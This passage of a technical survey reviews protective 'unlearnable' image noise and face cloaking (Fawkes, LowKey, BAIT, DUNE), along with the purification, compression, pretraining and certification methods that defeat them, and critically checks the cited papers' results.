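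Yu and co-workers added a second part to the network to recover some of the lost texture. This part learns a separate code for each class and tends to reproduce the perturbation, which the purifier can then subtract from the perturbed picture. The purifier therefore needs only the perturbed pictures and their labels.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models are more powerful denoisers because they have learned what whole pictures look like. *The Devil's Advocate* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) uses one in a method called AVATAR, which adds Gaussian noise to each training picture up to a chosen step and then denoises it. The developer does this once and can then train any network on the denoised pictures, while adversarial training has to be repeated for every new network.

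Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that adding Gaussian noise alone damages the object and is a poor way of removing the protection. The denoising steps restore the picture without the protection, because a model trained on clean pictures has not learned to put a dog pattern back.

The amount of noise is a compromise, and a simplified calculation shows where it lies. Suppose that clean pictures vary along some direction with standard deviation $s$, following a bell curve, and that the purifier adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An ideal diffusion model then returns a picture that keeps, on average, the share

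$$k = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

of whatever the original had along that direction, whether that came from the scene or from a perturbation. The table gives this share for a faint pattern, for a feature of medium strength and for overall brightness.

| Added noise | Faint pattern ($s=0.1$) | Medium feature ($s=1$) | Brightness ($s=5.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25 levels | 51% | 99% | 100% |
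| 75 levels | 10% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 255 levels | 1% | 50% | 97% |

With 8 levels of noise, the dog pattern survives almost intact. With 75 levels, the distance between the patterned dogs and the other pictures falls from 17 standard deviations to less than 2, and most of the object remains. With 255 levels, the noise removes the pattern but also half of every medium-sized feature, which the model replaces with plausible detail that may belong to another animal. The calculation also implies that a perturbation to something that naturally varies a great deal between pictures, such as brightness, would survive at every noise level in the table.

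Dolatabadi and colleagues tested seven kinds of noise on five datasets and four types of network, and report that AVATAR outperforms adversarial training. They also prove a theorem from which they conclude that no perturbation can be both imperceptible and protective. With $\delta$ for the perturbation, $d$ for the number of pixel values, $t^*$ for the chosen step and $\beta_{t^*}$ for the noise setting at that step, the theorem requires

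$$2\log\!\left(\frac{2\|\delta\|^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\right)\;\leq\; t^*\beta_{t^*}\;\leq\;\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

and then guarantees an average squared error of at most $2(\mu+1)\Delta$ between the purified picture and the clean one. $\Delta$ is an average squared distance from the clean picture, and $\mu$ is any positive constant.

The lower limit rises with the size of the perturbation, as they say, but hardly at all. For a CIFAR-10 picture on the usual diffusion-model scale of −1 to 1, the usual perturbation budget contributes about 24 to a sum of 12,312. The guarantee is also too loose to be useful. The two limits are compatible only if $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$, which allows a squared error of more than $5d$. The squared difference between any two pictures on this scale is at most $4d$. The case for diffusion purification therefore depends on the experiments.

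The later tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues include another diffusion purifier, ECLIPSE. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy to between 82% and 87% on ten of the twelve earlier kinds of noise they tried. The exceptions were the one-pixel shortcut (61%) and CUDA (34%).

### Where the purifier's clean images come from

A diffusion model must be trained on clean pictures, which the owner has tried to keep out of reach by protecting hers. AVATAR assumes that the developer already has a large model trained on similar pictures, for example on faces in general. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, object that earlier purifiers assumed the unprotected originals were available for training. They argue that an owner can perturb only her own pictures, so the purifier can be trained on a small unlabelled collection of other people's unprotected pictures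 of similar things from the web.

They call the purified pictures learnable examples. Because the substitute collection may differ from the protected one, they take more care than AVATAR does to keep each picture close to its starting point. During denoising, their program compares the picture with the protected one, both pixel by pixel and by the features a trained network extracts, and steers it towards a close match. This is safe to a degree because the protected picture looks almost exactly like the clean one, but a perfect match would bring back the perturbation too. They found that several rounds with a little noise work better than one round with a lot.

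Jiang, Sun and colleagues report that the method still works when the substitute pictures differ considerably from the protected ones, and that it restores pictures for training with or without labels. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that AVATAR beats adversarial training even when its diffusion model was trained on data from a different distribution. These findings are a more serious problem for owners than any particular accuracy figure, because a purifier can learn what faces look like from photographs of strangers, and the protected photographs then supply the appearance of one named person.

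If the owner's protection program is public, a developer can run it on her own pictures and train a network on the pairs of original and protected images. LightShed learns to remove protective noise from artworks this way.

### Backdoors and targeted poisons

Compression and denoising can also destroy a faint trigger. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) finds that earlier invisible triggers fail after lossy compression. In the paper's own attack, the attacker compresses the poisoned images with a mask that sets how much detail to keep in each region and compresses the other images uniformly, so the network can learn the mask's traces as the trigger. This backdoor survived another round of JPEG compression much better than an older backdoor hidden in the image's frequencies, although the result depended on the mask and the quality setting. Compressing the training data again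 is therefore not a reliable defence against an attacker who expects it.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) use diffusion denoising against targeted clean-label poisons and add a mathematical guarantee. In experiments with seven attacks, their defence cut the attacks' success rates to between 0 and 16% with negligible loss of accuracy.

The guarantee comes from a technique called randomised smoothing. The developer adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to the whole training set, denoises it, trains a model and records the label it gives to one test picture. She then repeats all of this many times with fresh noise and takes the most common label. If a share $p$ of the models gives that label, nobody can change the result with a perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

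$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof works because the random noise blurs the difference between a poisoned training set and a clean one. The denoiser can't undo this, since it gets only pictures that already carry the noise.

The length in this formula is that of all the changes to the training set combined. With $\sigma = 0.25$ (64 levels) and 99% agreement, $R$ is about 0.58. Perturbing a single CIFAR-10 picture to the usual limit makes a change of length 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover even one such picture. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 this way changes 500 pictures, with a total length of about 39. To establish 99% agreement with 99% confidence, the developer would have to train about 460 models and get the same prediction from all of them. The experimental success rates are evidence about the attacks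 that Hong and co-workers ran, while the certificate guarantees protection only against much smaller perturbations.

*PureGen* (2024) gives up the certificate in exchange for wider use. It can purify with a diffusion model, with an energy function $E$ that a network has learned, or with both. The energy is low for natural pictures and high for unnatural ones, and the program repeatedly takes a small step downhill and adds a little noise:

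$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla E(x) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The purifier needs no information about the attack or the model to be trained. The tests covered targeted poisons, including gradient matching, and a clean-label backdoor. The purifier is particularly well suited to countering gradient matching, because randomly disturbing each picture spoils the alignment that attack depends on.

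### Noise built to survive a countermeasure

Owners have responded by computing noise with a particular countermeasure in mind. Fu and co-workers did this for adversarial training in 2022. Their robust error-minimising noise includes the developer's added noise in the calculation:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\;\min_{\|n_i\|_\infty\leq b}\;\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\leq r}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+n_i+a_i),\,c_i\big)$$

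The owner looks for noise that still makes the picture easy to fit after the worst change a developer could add. In the comparison by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, noise made with $b$ at eight levels and $r$ at four held adversarial training with a limit of four levels to 34.45% accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained with a limit of eight levels and reached 87.07%. They used three PGD steps instead of ten, so the larger limit probably explains the difference. Doubling the limit lowers accuracy on clean pictures by a few points, but the developer can do it after the owner has published her pictures, when she can no longer recompute the noise.

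Stable error-minimising noise, from 2024, takes less computation than robust error-minimising noise because it uses random changes in place of the worst-case change. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested both against adversarial training, the stable version did better. Neither was effective against JPEG compression or diffusion purification.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion (ECLIPSE) |
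|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.26% | 69.72% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 82.07% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.81% | 59.12% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 82.05% |
| Stable error-minimising | 15.94% | 32.43% | 31.94% | 81.58% | 85.82% |
| CUDA | 25.48% | 49.32% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 34.18% |
| Dual-branch | 13.26% | 24.96% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 57.49% |

The last row is DUNE, the method proposed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. It combines two cues that call for different countermeasures. The first is ordinary fine noise of up to eight levels, computed with 30 PGD steps to make each picture resemble a fixed wrong class. The second is a small colour shift, with separate values for red, green and blue that are the same for every picture in a class. A search program picks the three values that best suggest the wrong class. Both calculations use five snapshots of a surrogate, taken at different points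 in its training, so that the noise doesn't depend on the peculiarities of a single network.

JPEG removes the fine noise but keeps the colour shift, since a uniform change of colour is the strongest and smoothest wave in a block. Greyscale weakens the colour shift but leaves the fine noise. Diffusion purification also has trouble removing the shift, for the same reason that brightness survives in the table above. JPEG restored accuracy to 80.66% when Wang, Zhang and colleagues used only the fine noise, from a single surrogate, and to 47.25% when they used only the colour shift.

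The comparison somewhat favours DUNE, because its colour shift comes on top of the eight levels. Measures of visual similarity limit the shift, but it is exempt from the usual budget that most rivals have to stay within. The result also depends on the dataset. On 100 classes of ImageNet, DUNE had almost no advantage against UEraser, a countermeasure that trains on strongly distorted copies of the pictures. UEraser reached 49.22% accuracy with DUNE and between 50% and 53% with four older kinds of noise.

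Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested DUNE against developers who know how it works. Adding random colour shifts and random fine noise to the training pictures kept accuracy below 30%. Replacing the random fine noise with adversarial training did somewhat better. The best result came from normalising the colour channels of each picture separately and then applying JPEG, which brought a ResNet-18 to 67.97%. Normalising helps because subtracting each picture's average red removes a constant shift of red. Their statement that accuracy stays below 60% under countermeasures therefore holds only for the seven standard ones. JPEG alone reached about 81% against the fine noise, which suggests that a better way of removing DUNE's colour shift might recover more.

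COIN, from 2025, is a specialised countermeasure to class-wise filters such as CUDA's, and it works by applying random transformations to the images. In the same tests, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images from 25% to 72%. It did little against error-minimising noise (19%), so a developer has to know or guess that the images were filtered. The comparison leaves out imperfect restoration, and nobody seems to have published a test of COIN against it.

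### Searching for a distortion that works

The newest countermeasure, from October 2026, tries to find the right distortion automatically. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, start by training a surrogate on the protected pictures until it has learned the shortcut. They freeze it and search through up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring, inverting bright pixels and changing colours, for combinations that raise its loss. With $T$ for the combined distortion and $f_w$ for the frozen surrogate, the search minimises

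$$-\,\ell\big(f_w(T(x)),\,c\big) + 0.1\,\|\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\|^2 + 0.1\,\|T(x)-x\|^2$$

The first term rewards distortions that break the shortcut. Blacking out the picture would also raise the loss, so the other two terms penalise large changes to the pixels and to the features $\phi$ of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

A new network then trains on distorted pictures for 200 passes. In the first 50, the program makes several distorted versions of each picture and uses the one with the highest loss, a schedule borrowed from UEraser (2023). UEraser picks at random from only three kinds of distortion and doesn't search for good ones in advance.

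| Noise on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Learned distortions | Random choice from the same operations | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Autoregressive | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

The new method is not an advance in accuracy, since the older UEraser beat it on all six kinds of noise that Dang and colleagues tried. They present a narrower result, that searching with gradients is better than choosing at random from the same operations. Even this is doubtful for error-minimising noise. The lead of 2.7 points on a ResNet-18 shrinks to almost nothing on two other networks, and one of those slightly favours random choice. (The figures for error-maximising noise on the ResNet-18 repeat those for error-minimising noise exactly, for both methods, which may be a copying error.)

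The scores in the other rows are low because the search had used only pictures with error-minimising noise. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search on NTGA pictures, accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, well above random choice. The second figure is more relevant because a developer would normally search on the collection she wants to use.

UEraser's results are less certain than they look here. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 45.83% accuracy for it on autoregressive noise, while Dang and colleagues measured 89.36%. The first group trained for 80 passes and the second for 200, which may explain much of the gap, since UEraser is known to need long training. DUNE kept accuracy at 19.55% against UEraser on CIFAR-10, but it might not do so against a developer who trained for longer.

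*Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested noise made to withstand its compression and found that it still fell short of reliable protection. Dang and colleagues consider compression easy to prepare for, because an owner has only a few operations to anticipate. They argue that their own method is harder to prepare for, because its search will move to whichever operation the owner overlooked. They base this claim on an argument about gradients and leave testing it against noise computed for all 18 operations to future work.

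## When only some images are altered, or the model is trained differently

A developer who has some unaltered pictures, or a network already trained to recognize animals, may not need to remove the noise. Nearly all the accuracy figures given so far for unlearnable examples come from experiments in which every training image carried noise and the network started from random weights. In practice, developers who scrape pictures collect them from many people, most of whom have not protected them, and often start from a network already trained on other photographs.

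### Mixing altered and clean images

Huang, Styborski and colleagues altered a random share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They trained one ResNet-18 on all the pictures and another on only the unaltered ones. The last three columns give the accuracy of the model trained on all the pictures, for three kinds of noise.

| Share altered | Clean pictures left | Clean pictures alone | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Imperfect restoration |
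|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 93.86% | – | – | – |
| 20% | 40,000 | 92.38% | 94.02% | 92.57% | 93.07% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 91.74% | 92.72% | 91.16% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 20,000 | 87.84% | 90.71% | 90.72% | 89.89% |
| 80% | 10,000 | 77.36% | 85.75% | 88.11% | 85.70% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 32.53% | 12.45% | 10.39% |

The noise no longer ruins the model when a fifth of the training images are clean, because the network has to learn what objects such as dogs look like to label the clean images.

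Huang, Styborski and colleagues say accuracy is similar with and without the altered pictures. This is fair when up to 40% are altered, since the difference is less than two points. When 80% are altered, however, adding the pictures with error-minimising noise raised accuracy by 8.4 points and removed more than a third of the errors. All eight kinds of noise they tested gave gains of 8 to 11 points at 80%, so the network seems to have learned something from the altered pictures.

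Interpolating between 10,000 and 20,000 pictures in the clean-only column suggests that about 18,000 clean pictures would have given an accuracy of 85.75%. The 40,000 altered pictures therefore helped about as much as 8,000 clean ones, or a fifth as much per picture. Pictures with error-maximising noise helped slightly more, although that noise does more damage when every picture has it.

These estimates may be too high, because a network trained on 10,000 clean pictures can probably score above 77.36%. Yu and colleagues reached 82.6% with only 5,000. If both networks made the same number of passes through their training data, the one trained on the clean fifth had only a fifth as many weight updates, which would put it at a disadvantage whatever the altered pictures contained.

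A second experiment suggests that the number of updates isn't the whole explanation. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mixed clean and altered CIFAR-10 pictures in the same way but started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With 80% altered, training on the clean pictures alone gave 73.88% accuracy. Adding pictures with error-minimising noise raised this to 80.52%, while adding the same number with the researchers' own noise, BAIT, raised it only to 74.95%. The two mixtures are the same size, so the difference must come from the noise. BAIT pictures helped more with 90% altered, raising accuracy from 67.57% to 71.88%.

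### Ruining a model and withholding one's own pictures

Writers often conflate the claim that altered pictures can spoil the whole model with the claim that a contributor can make her own pictures useless to whoever takes them. These results have different implications for each claim.

The evidence suggests that an attacker can't spoil the whole model without altering almost every picture. Across all the mixtures in both experiments, adding altered pictures lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points compared with training on the clean ones alone. An attacker who controls half of a dataset would do about as much harm, and usually more, by withholding those pictures as by altering them. A small share of altered pictures can be enough to create a backdoor, however.

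The evidence partly supports the claim about a contributor's own pictures. Altered pictures improved accuracy much less than clean ones in the mixtures where a difference could be detected, and pictures altered with BAIT added almost nothing at most of the proportions tested. But the experiments measured average accuracy on ten broad classes. A network that learns nothing from one person's dog pictures can still learn to recognize dogs from other people's, so this measure can't show whether it learned anything specific to that person's pictures.

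Random mixing also leaves clean examples in every class. If one person supplies and alters all the pictures in a class, such as photographs of her own face, the network has no clean examples of that class to correct the shortcut. Her protection might therefore work much better than the 80% row suggests, but neither experiment tested this. Huang, Styborski and colleagues cite studies of protected artworks as evidence that individuals can still protect their own work, but those studies concern image generators, not recognition models.

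### Training without labels

In SimCLR, a common method of self-supervised learning, the program makes two copies of each picture with different random crops and colour changes. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give copies of different pictures different ones. For copy $i$ with features $z_i$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s(z_i,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

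where $z_i'$ are the features of the other copy of the same picture, $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including $z_i'$. This is called contrastive learning. Huang, Styborski and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on fully altered sets, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its features.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
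|---|---|---|
| None | 90.55% | 70.96% |
| Error-minimising | 88.45% | 50.02% |
| Autoregressive | 86.86% | – |
| Error-maximising | 75.77% | 41.80% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 73.08% | 18.76% |
| CUDA | 66.58% | 26.12% |
| Imperfect restoration | 43.24% | 9.30% |

When the network learned its features without labels, error-minimising noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about two points, compared with 61 in training with labels. The noise works by making labels easy to predict, which doesn't matter when the network isn't predicting them. Huang, Styborski and colleagues add that the network learns to ignore whatever the random distortions change, including noise that cropping or recolouring disrupts. CUDA and imperfect restoration work better because their filters affect the whole picture and leave traces that survive crops, flips and colour shifts.

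As in the tests with labels, the ImageNet figures for error-minimising, error-maximising and contrastive noise probably overstate the damage, because those training sets seem to have been a fifth as large.

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) describes contrastive poisoning as the first effective availability attack designed for contrastive learning. The attack adapts error-minimising noise to the contrastive loss. The noise makes two copies of a picture easy to match, so the network can match them while learning less about what the picture shows.

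He and colleagues report that their attack also harms training with labels, whereas Huang, Styborski and colleagues found almost no such effect. This may be because Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested the version that computes noise separately for each picture. They acknowledge that the version with one pattern per class had some effect on training both with labels and by self-supervision, though self-supervised accuracy was still between 60.7% and 68.0%.

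He and colleagues also found that contrastive methods resist poisoning better when they have a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network whose weights follow a slow average of the first copy's weights. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tried four self-supervised methods against imperfect restoration, and a momentum encoder evidently helped little against that noise. The two methods that have one, MoCo v3 and BYOL, reached the highest accuracies on ImageNet, but these were only 10.58% and 11.6%, compared with 9.3% for SimCLR and 7.82% for SimSiam.

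### Why a pretrained model resists the shortcut

Fine-tuning a pretrained network also makes the noise less effective. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise reached 16.42% accuracy, while one that started from ImageNet weights reached 61.82%. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network reached 55.53% with the noise and 55.73% without it, so the noise gave almost no protection.

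A pretrained network already has features for fur and ears and only has to connect them to the label, so the real content of the image, like the noise, becomes an easy cue. Three observations support this explanation.

- When Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily.
- Error-minimising noise hardly let the weights of a new network change during training, but a pretrained network's weights changed about as much as they did on clean pictures.
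- The pretrained network's accuracy on clean test pictures rose together with its accuracy on the altered training pictures, so the changes in its weights were teaching it real content.

As with autoregressive noise, freezing the early layers helps the developer further. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that a pretrained network with frozen early layers gives nearly the same features for a clean picture and its altered version, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks. Their explanation is that most of the energy in a photograph is in coarse structure, which pretrained early layers pick up well, while most of the noise is in finer detail. With error-minimising noise, freezing the first two of the four blocks gave 64.93% accuracy, and freezing the last two gave 43.15%.

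An owner could respond by computing her noise on the pretrained network itself, but she would have to guess which weights the developer will use. Wang, Ni and colleagues computed noise for one set of ImageNet weights and held accuracy to 28% when the developer used the same set. Accuracy rose to 45% or more with other pretrained weights, including others trained on ImageNet.

### How BAIT responds

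BAIT uses one pattern per class and makes each pattern strong enough to override what the picture shows. Write $x$ for a picture of class $i$, $j$ for some other class, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ for the two classes' patterns. The objective is

$$\min_{n}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+n_j),\,j\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+n_i),\,i\big)\Big]$$

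The second line is ordinary training, in which a pretrained surrogate learns to classify a dog image with the dog pattern as "dog". The first line changes the frog pattern until the surrogate classifies a dog image with the frog pattern as "frog". The program avoids solving the inner problem fully by training a copy of the surrogate for one step, using that copy to improve the patterns, and repeating.

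The wrong class gets harder to reach as the program runs. It is first the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then a random class, and finally the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. With only the first stage, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the second stage lowered this to 20.60%, and adding the third lowered it to 14.40%.

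| Fine-tuning set (pretrained ResNet-18) | Unaltered | Error-minimising | Synthetic separable | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 54.20% | 14.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.73% | 55.53% | 36.98% | 20.77% |
| SVHN | 90.96% | 37.55% | 38.91% | 14.37% |

The objective seems to matter more than whether the surrogate is pretrained. When Li, Xu and colleagues used a pretrained surrogate with the error-minimising method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only to 59.84%. That surrogate can soon recognise the dog from its content, so its loss is low and strengthening the dog pattern would reduce it little. Even when BAIT was computed on a surrogate with random weights, the pretrained network reached only 22.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

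BAIT may be easier to defeat than the table suggests. Strong JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 10, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean pictures compressed the same way. At a setting of 20, accuracy reached only 27.48%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' projection also works best on patterns that repeat across a class, but Li, Xu and colleagues did not test it, only compression and three ways of distorting or mixing the training pictures.

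The fine-tuning was also fairly weak. Even on unaltered CIFAR-10, the model reached only 84% accuracy, about ten points less than a ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from scratch, so these figures don't show how well BAIT would work against a better-tuned model.

### Transfer across architectures

Wang, Ni and colleagues computed noise on a surrogate ResNet-18 and tested it on four networks with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers. The last column shows their own method, shallow semantic camouflage, which keeps certain statistics of the surrogate's early features close to those of clean images so that the noise can pass through frozen layers.

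| Pretrained network (CIFAR-10) | Error-minimising | Autoregressive | Shallow semantic camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.19% | 64.05% | 32.96% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.45% | 73.56% | 35.44% |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.28% | 53.17% | 27.95% |
| VGG-11 | 68.83% | 80.73% | 42.17% |

The camouflaged noise works best on every network, but an accuracy of 28 to 42% is well above guessing. The differences between networks are as large as many of the differences between methods, so a ranking based on ResNet-18 alone is unreliable. Li, Xu and colleagues found that pretrained vision transformers were more resistant to the noise than convolutional networks. One earlier kind of noise, meant to be transferable, left accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10. BAIT did better than its rivals on these models too, but neither study compared it with shallow semantic camouflage.

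Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested imperfect restoration, which needs no surrogate, on six networks trained from scratch with adversarial training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 14% and 19% for four convolutional networks, 32% for a ResNet-18 and 35% for a small vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy was the highest of the six, but it reached only 47.84% when trained the same way on clean pictures. It reached 44.93% when trained on pictures altered with CUDA, so CUDA's blur hardly affected it.

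### What a certificate can guarantee

Tests on particular networks can't rule out that another network will do better. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, therefore look for a guaranteed upper limit on accuracy. They train a surrogate with weights $\hat\theta$ on the altered pictures. Then, 1,000 times, they add Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to all the weights in $\hat\theta$ and measure the resulting network's accuracy on clean test pictures.

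Their theorem covers networks whose weights somebody draws at random from a Gaussian of the same strength, centred at most a distance $\eta$ from $\hat\theta$. With probability at least $q$, such a network is no more accurate than the share $\bar q$ of the networks around $\hat\theta$, where

$$\bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

and $\Phi$ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. For $q=0.9$, $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$, $\bar q$ is about 99.4%, so the limit is roughly the accuracy of the sixth-best of the 1,000 networks, or slightly higher to allow for sampling error.

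Wang, Xue and colleagues also try to lower this limit by computing error-minimising noise, with one pattern per class, while randomly changing the surrogate's weights. With the settings above, the certified limit is 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Their noise lowers the limit only slightly more than ordinary error-minimising noise does. When they trained the surrogates on finished noise, the limits on CIFAR-10 were 13.43% for theirs and 14.33% for the ordinary kind.

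The certificate limits the accuracy of most randomly drawn weights, but a developer doesn't choose weights at random. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 normally on their altered pictures and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean ones, keeping its weights close to where they started. Its accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37%, and most of the recovery in these tests required changing the weights by a distance of 1 or less. This result is consistent with the theorem because the fine-tuning started from a different network than the surrogate and searched for good weights that a random draw would almost never produce. When the researchers fine-tuned the surrogate, accuracy rose only to 12.98%.

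It's doubtful whether the certificate covers even the network a scraper would get by ordinary training. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained ten networks on the altered pictures and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of only 0.01. They conclude that the certified set can cover such networks, since its Gaussian noise spreads much more widely. But over 11 million weights, differences of 0.01 add up to a distance of about 33, far more than the certified distance of 1. A random draw with $\sigma=0.25$, the smaller strength they used, would typically land about 830 from its centre, so a normally trained network isn't a typical random draw either.

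The recovery to 72% is a problem for the certificate, but it doesn't show that the altered pictures were useful to the developer. In Huang, Styborski and colleagues' experiment, a network trained from scratch on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures alone reached 77.36%.

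## Protective noise on faces and artworks

In face recognition, each person is a class, so one person can alter every picture in her class. A 2021 study by Huang, Ma and colleagues found that this can protect her even when nearly everyone else's pictures are clean. From a collection of photographs of 10,575 people, they added error-minimising noise to all the training pictures of 50 people and left the rest unaltered. They computed the noise with photographs of 100 people from another collection. A network trained on the whole set recognised 86% of new, unaltered pictures of the unprotected people, but only 16% of those of the protected people.

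However, the same network could still judge well whether two photographs showed the same person, even for the 50 protected people, because it had learned from everyone else how faces differ. It lost nearly all of this ability only when Huang, Ma and colleagues altered the entire training set. The chance that it rated a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one then fell from 99.75% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers note that clean pictures of 2,622 people are enough to train a good face network, so a few protected users can't prevent anyone from building one.

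### Fawkes

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that people can run on their photographs before posting them. The program alters each photograph so that the features a face recognition network extracts from it are closer to those of a stranger.

1. The program looks at several people in a public collection and picks one whose average features are very different from the user's.
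2. For each of the user's photographs $x$, it takes a photograph $x_T$ of that stranger and searches for a perturbation $n$, which Shan and colleagues call a cloak.
3. The user posts only the cloaked photographs and removes her name from pictures that other people have posted.

With $g$ for the features and $D$ for a measure of visible difference, the second step solves

$$\min_n\;\|g(x+n)-g(x_T)\|\quad\text{where}\quad D(x,\,x+n)\leq 0.007$$

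$D$ is structural dissimilarity, usually defined as $(1 - \text{SSIM})/2$, so the limit corresponds to an SSIM of about 0.986. The average cloak had a Euclidean length of 5.44. If that length was measured with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, it equals a change of about 3.6 levels per value on the 0 to 255 scale when spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

Feature collision uses nearly the same formula to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, whereas a cloak is meant to protect the user in every future picture. The recogniser learns to associate her name with the stranger's features. When a street camera captures her real features, the recogniser gives the picture the name of whoever is closest to them. The stranger doesn't have to be in the recogniser's training set, but someone else in it must have features close enough to hers. In one test, cloaks worked 68% of the time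 when the recogniser was trained on only two people and more than 99% of the time when it was trained on more than six.

A cloak computed on one network shifted an image's features much less in another. Shan and colleagues therefore adversarially trained the user's network before computing cloaks on it. These "robust" cloaks protected users at least 95% of the time against recognisers built on other networks.

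They also tested three commercial services, uploading 50 cloaked photographs of one of the researchers to each and asking it to identify 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks prevented every identification by Microsoft's Azure Face, 34% of those by Amazon's Rekognition and none by Face++, a Chinese service. Robust cloaks prevented every identification by all three. This result is encouraging, but a test on one person's photographs is weak evidence of how well the program works for other people.

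### LowKey

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) objects that large recognition systems usually don't train on the people they identify. The operator stores a gallery of labelled pictures, such as passport photographs and social media profile pictures. When a new picture, called a probe, arrives, a pretrained network extracts its features, and the system looks for the gallery pictures with the closest features.

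LowKey corrupts the gallery. It moves the features of each posted picture away from their original position without choosing a stranger to move them towards. Leaving out scaling factors, it searches for an altered picture $x'$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big(\|g_i(x)-g_i(x')\|^2+\|g_i(x)-g_i(B(x'))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,P(x,x')$$

The sum covers four face networks so that the noise doesn't depend on the quirks of one. Each $g_i$ includes finding, cropping and resizing the face, as a real system would. $P$ penalises visible changes, with weight $\alpha$.

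$B$ is a Gaussian blur, included in case the operator smooths the pictures. Noise computed with $B$ still worked after smoothing because it consisted of broader, softer changes, whereas noise computed without $B$ stopped working.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey and Fawkes on pictures of 530 celebrities. They protected every gallery picture of 100 of the celebrities and used unaltered pictures as probes. For Amazon's service, they also added a million pictures of other people to the gallery. The table shows the share of probes that each service identified correctly. In the middle row, a probe counts as correctly identified if the right person is among the 50 closest matches, since police often work from a list of suspects.

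| Test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

These results for Fawkes are hard to reconcile with a perfect score on the same two services. Cherepanova and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, but they used Fawkes's own code at its strongest setting and tested it on far more people. They also dispute that cloaks are imperceptible, and mention a *New York Times* journalist who found the pictures in a demonstration heavily distorted.

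### A picture cannot be changed after it is copied

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. Once someone has copied a user's picture, the user can't change the noise in that copy, but whoever has it can try new models on it for years. Faces change slowly, so old pictures remain useful for recognition. The noise would therefore have to work against every future model, because a single model that resists it is enough to recognize the user.

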